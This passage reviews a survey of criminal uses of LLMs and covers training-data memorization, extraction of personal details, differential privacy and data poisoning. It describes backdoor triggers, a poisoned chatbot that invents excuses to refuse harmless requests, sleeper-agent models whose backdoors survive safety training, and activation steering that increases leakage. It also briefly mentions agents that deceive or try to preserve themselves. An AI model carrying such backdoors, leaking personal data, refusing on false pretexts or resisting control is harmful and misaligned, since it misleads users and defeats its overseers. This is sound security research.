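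Invented references are easier to classify because a cited paper either exists or does not. GPTZero, another detection company, checked more than 4,800 papers accepted by the NeurIPS conference in 2025 and reported about 100 invented references in roughly 50 of them. That is only about 1% of the papers, but each had passed peer review at one of the field's most selective conferences. A false reference shows that nobody checked that citation properly, though it does not prove that the paper's results are false.

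Health research shows the clearest sign of mass-produced papers. In *Explosion of Formulaic Research Articles*, Suchak and colleagues (2025) counted papers that used a large public American health survey to link a single factor to a disease. Journals published about four a year between 2014 and 2021, but 190 in the first ten months or so of 2024. Many ignored other likely causes or tested so many possible links that some would look significant by chance. Suchak and colleagues suspected AI-assisted workflows and paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of ready-made papers, but the count cannot establish who or what wrote them. A plagiarism checker would be little help against such papers, because their wording can be original even if they add nothing reliable to medical knowledge.

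## Data memorization, data poisoning and the survey's reception

Most of the threat research that Mozes and colleagues cite concerns memorization and poisoning. It consists largely of controlled experiments, but some of the figures seem more alarming than they are.

### How much a model remembers

An LLM learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in its training text, mostly by picking up general patterns but partly by memorizing particular passages. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. Each passage came from a single document. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on web pages, so the details were already public, but a model trained on private files could leak their contents in the same way.

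The 2020 team identified about 600 memorized passages by hand in 40 gigabytes of training text. This showed that memorization happens, but not how common it is. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, could measure it better because they had the training data. They gave each model the beginning of a passage and counted the passage as memorized only if the model continued it exactly for 50 tokens, or about 25 words. They worked mainly with GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters.

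Larger models memorized more, and a tenfold increase in size raised the share of passages completed by 19 percentage points. Models rarely reproduced text that appeared only a few times in their training data, but often reproduced text repeated hundreds of times. Longer context also increased completions, with the largest model completing 33% of passages when given the preceding 50 tokens and 65% when given 450.

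A model might complete some passages by guessing, so the team ran the same test on GPT-2, which was trained on different text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. GPT-Neo had therefore memorized most of the passages it completed.

Mozes and colleagues report that the largest GPT-Neo model completed almost 60% of passages, and conclude that such models memorize "a considerable fraction of their training data". The 60% appears to come from a sample that deliberately over-represented repeated text, with as many passages that occurred about 800 times as passages that occurred about seven times. The 2022 paper warns against reading much into the absolute level in that sample. Its estimate for the whole training set is at least 1%, which is still about eight gigabytes of text. The 60% figure therefore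 overstates the risk to someone whose phone number appears on one web page, especially as an attacker would seldom have the 450 tokens that came before it.

### Names in court cases

Private details are more exposed when a company fine-tunes a public model, which means training it further on the company's own files. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023), Lukas, Salem and colleagues fine-tuned several sizes of GPT-2 on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, emails from the energy company Enron, and reviews of health-care facilities. They had the models generate several million tokens and compared the personal details in the output with those in the training data. They excluded any detail that the public GPT-2 also produced, since fine-tuning could not have been the source.

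Recall is the share of the personal details in the data that an attacker recovers, and precision is the share of the details produced that are genuine. For GPT-2 Large and the court cases, recall was 23% and precision 30%. If the cases had held 1,000 personal details, the model would have produced some 770, of which about 230 were genuine. The other 540 would have been wrong, and the attacker would have had to tell them from the genuine ones. The early output is more useful to an attacker, because precision was about 50% in the first 500,000 tokens and fell as the model wrote more.

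Lukas and colleagues then repeated the experiment with differential privacy, a training method that adds noise to limit how much any one record can affect the model. Both figures fell to about 3%. In the same example, only about 30 of the attacker's roughly 1,000 details would be genuine, so the attacker would have little reason to believe any of them.

The method comes with a mathematical guarantee. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one record. For any set of outcomes O, the training method M must satisfy

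Pr(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ O) + δ,

where smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. Lukas and colleagues set ε at 8, similar to values that Apple and Google had used in products. Since e^8 is nearly 3,000, the guarantee alone would let one record make an outcome thousands of times more likely. The protection they measured was much better than the guarantee required.

The guarantee also covers individual records, rather than the facts people want to protect. If ten colleagues mention the same home address in their emails, removing one email barely changes what the model can learn about it. Differential privacy was also less effective on the other two datasets. Recall fell from 7% to 2% on the Enron emails, and only from 14% to 7% on the health-care reviews. Mozes and colleagues cite only the fall to 3% on the court cases, where the method worked best. Differential privacy also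 raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts new text, from 9 to 14.

Attackers can recover a missing detail more accurately if they already have a list of candidates. Lukas and colleagues blanked out a detail in a court case and gave GPT-2 Large 100 candidates, including the right one. The model picked correctly 70% of the time, or 8% of the time after differentially private training. Mozes and colleagues repeat both percentages but omit the number of candidates, so readers can't tell that 8% is still eight times the rate expected by chance.

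However, a model can also infer a correct answer from cues in the text it is given, without having memorized it. If an email mentions johndoe.com, for example, the model can guess that the recipient is John Doe. Lukas and colleagues therefore discarded details that GPT-2 could already predict before fine-tuning, and *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) proposes a framework that controls for such cues.

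An alternative is to remove personal details before training. When Lukas and colleagues did this with automatic tagging software, extraction fell to zero. But they used the same software to look for leaks afterwards, so names it failed to remove from the training data could also have gone undetected in the model's output.

Recent work suggests that prompt-based tests understate the risk of some models leaking personal details. In *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models*, Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues (2026) found patterns in models' internal activity that make them more likely to produce such details, whatever the prompt. Strengthening these patterns caused substantially more leakage than existing prompt-based attacks, with little loss in text quality, and the team did not need the training data to find them. Anyone who downloads an open model can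 alter it in this way, but users of a hosted chatbot cannot. Developers may also be able to use these patterns to reduce leaks.

### Poisoned data and altered models

Mozes and colleagues illustrate poisoning with a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative. An attacker adds training examples that pair the name "James Bond" with the label "negative". The model then labels any text containing the name negative, even a glowing film review, and handles other texts normally. The name is called a trigger and the hidden behaviour a backdoor. Ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor because they probably don't contain the trigger.

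A backdoor can do more harm in a chatbot than in a text classifier, because a chatbot can do more than label texts. Mozes and colleagues describe an experiment by Shu and colleagues in which a poisoned model refused harmless requests with plausible excuses, such as saying it couldn't help fix an air conditioner because it had no access to the machine. In another experiment, Yan and colleagues poisoned 1% of the examples used to fine-tune a model with 7 billion parameters. On subjects the researchers had chosen, the model then answered as if the user had added an instruction, such as to describe a politician negatively. Filtering the training data for quality reduced the effect more than telling the finished model to avoid bias.

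The survey has one example under the heading "Data poisoning in the real world". Huynh and Hardouin altered GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome but still did well on other tasks. They then uploaded it under a misleading name to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. This showed well how a developer could unknowingly pick up a tampered model. But Huynh and Hardouin edited the finished model, not its training data, so the example does not meet the survey's own definition of poisoning. It was also done by researchers as a demonstration, and Mozes and colleagues cite no case of a criminal poisoning an LLM.

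They also stretch the definition by counting toxic and biased web text as "unintended data poisoning". Nobody put that text online to corrupt a model, and elsewhere they say they cover only intended attacks.

Later evidence suggests that poisoning requires few examples. Li and Fung (2025), in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, describe BackdoorLLM, a benchmark that covers eight kinds of backdoor attack and eight open models. Attacks worked with as few as 15 to 100 poisoned samples, and defences applied after training often failed to remove the backdoor. Participants in Griffin's earlier workshops ranked poisoning lower because they thought trusted data sources would be hard to tamper with. These results weaken that reason, since an attacker who needs only a few dozen examples may not have to control a whole source. The attacker would still have to get those examples into the training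 set of a model that people use, and the benchmark does not measure how often that is possible.

The evidence on removing backdoors was already mixed in 2023. Mozes and colleagues cite one study in which a little further training removed the backdoor, provided the defender had full access to the model, and another in which further training failed. Li and Fung add work by Hubinger and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models with a backdoor that survived safety training. In some cases the training seemed to make the model better at hiding the backdoor. A company that downloads a model of unknown origin therefore cannot count on further training to make it safe.

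### Do attacks on a model belong beside uses of one?

Poisoning meets the survey's definition of a threat because it manipulates a model, but it doesn't have to involve generating anything. The James Bond model, for example, only labels text.

Memorization is an awkward fit for a different reason. The model does generate the harmful text, but a leak can happen without anyone having an illicit purpose. A user could receive a stranger's phone number by accident. The leak harms the person whose information was in the training data, who may never have used an LLM.

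There is still a good case for including both. Most people who poison a model presumably want it to do something for them, such as spread a falsehood, promote a product or write insecure code, and the harm reaches the public through the model's output. Users of the altered GPT-J don't know that it produces misinformation, whereas anyone who paid for WormGPT knew what it was for. A survey that covered only deliberate requests for harmful text would leave out this kind of harm. Police may also care more about the resulting crime than about whether the criminal typed a request or tampered with a training set.

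But the same argument would make jailbreaking a threat, since a jailbreaker also manipulates a model to produce harmful text. Mozes and colleagues class jailbreaking as a vulnerability because it defeats a safeguard, and they have trouble separating threats from vulnerabilities. A paper on poisoning web-scale training data appears under prompt injection, in the section on vulnerabilities, rather than with the other work on poisoning. The survey would have been clearer if it had kept both subjects but put uses of a model under one heading and attacks on it under another.

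Several later surveys make similar divisions. Yao, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy*, sorted 281 papers into "the Good" (uses that improve security), "the Bad" (offensive uses) and "the Ugly" (weaknesses in the models and defences against them). Abdali, Anarfi and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Large Language Models*, likewise treat misuse separately from attacks, which they divide into attacks on the model itself, its training and its use. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025), in *LLM Security*, cover only attacks on models, and separate attacks during training from later ones. Li and Fung have four categories: prompt injection and jailbreaking, adversarial attacks such as poisoning, misuse by malicious actors, and risks from autonomous agents.

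| Survey | Misinformation | Data poisoning | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozes and colleagues | Threat | Threat | Vulnerability |
| Yao and colleagues | Offensive use | Weakness in the model | Weakness in the model |
| Abdali and colleagues | Misuse | Attack during training | Attack during use |
| Li and Fung | Misuse | Adversarial attack | Prompt injection and jailbreaking |

Of these four, only Mozes and colleagues put misinformation and poisoning in the same group. The newer schemes also have problems. Yao and colleagues divide offensive uses by the part of a computer system they affect, so phishing is a network-level attack while fraud and social engineering are user-level attacks. Mozes and colleagues sensibly keep all three together. Li and Fung discuss Morris-II, an experimental worm that spread through AI email assistants, under both prompt injection and misuse because it fits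 both categories.

### What the categories leave out

Mozes and colleagues mention help with illicit drugs in their introduction, but none of their six threat categories covers it or chemical and biological harm more generally. Their example of jailbreaking, a request for advice on getting away with a bank robbery, doesn't fit any of the categories either. A category for advice on committing physical crimes would have covered drugs, weapons and robbery.

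The threats section also omits harms that the survey's section on prevention measures covers. The prevention section describes filters for hateful content, harassment, violence and self-harm, and large efforts to test models for offensive language.

The survey's omission of autonomous agents is easier to defend. Li and Fung's fourth category includes models that pursue goals their users did not intend, deceive people or try to preserve themselves. These risks can arise without a criminal, so they fall outside a survey of illicit uses. An agent that carries out a break-in for a criminal does fall within the survey's subject, but this is both misuse and the work of an agent, so Li and Fung's categories do not settle where it belongs.

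### Coverage and citations

dblp, a bibliography of computer science, lists the survey as a 2023 preprint, and Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal still cited it as one in 2025. Mozes discussed it on the podcast Data Skeptic in September 2023. The trade site Cyber Security News also summarized it and passed on its call for peer review, but did not mention memorization or poisoning. The article listed prompt injection among criminals' "illicit purposes", next to fraud and malware, although the survey treats it as a vulnerability.

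Other researchers have cited the survey mostly in passing. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal cite it as one of thirteen works supporting the general claim that security threats grow as more sectors adopt LLMs. Yao and colleagues cite "Maximilian et al.", apparently Mozes under his first name, for a discussion of weaknesses that cybercriminals exploit and the need for measures against them.

Abdali and colleagues cite "Mozes et al., 2023" twice in one sentence, once for spreading misinformation and propaganda and once for "bypassing corporate security protocols". If they mean this survey, the first citation is sound, but the second is hard to support because the survey has no passage on corporate security protocols. The nearest material is on jailbreaking and prompt injection, which bypass a model's safeguards rather than a company's.

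None of these passages uses the survey's division into threats, prevention measures and vulnerabilities. None criticizes the survey either, so they are not the source of the objections above to its definition of a threat and the categories it leaves out.
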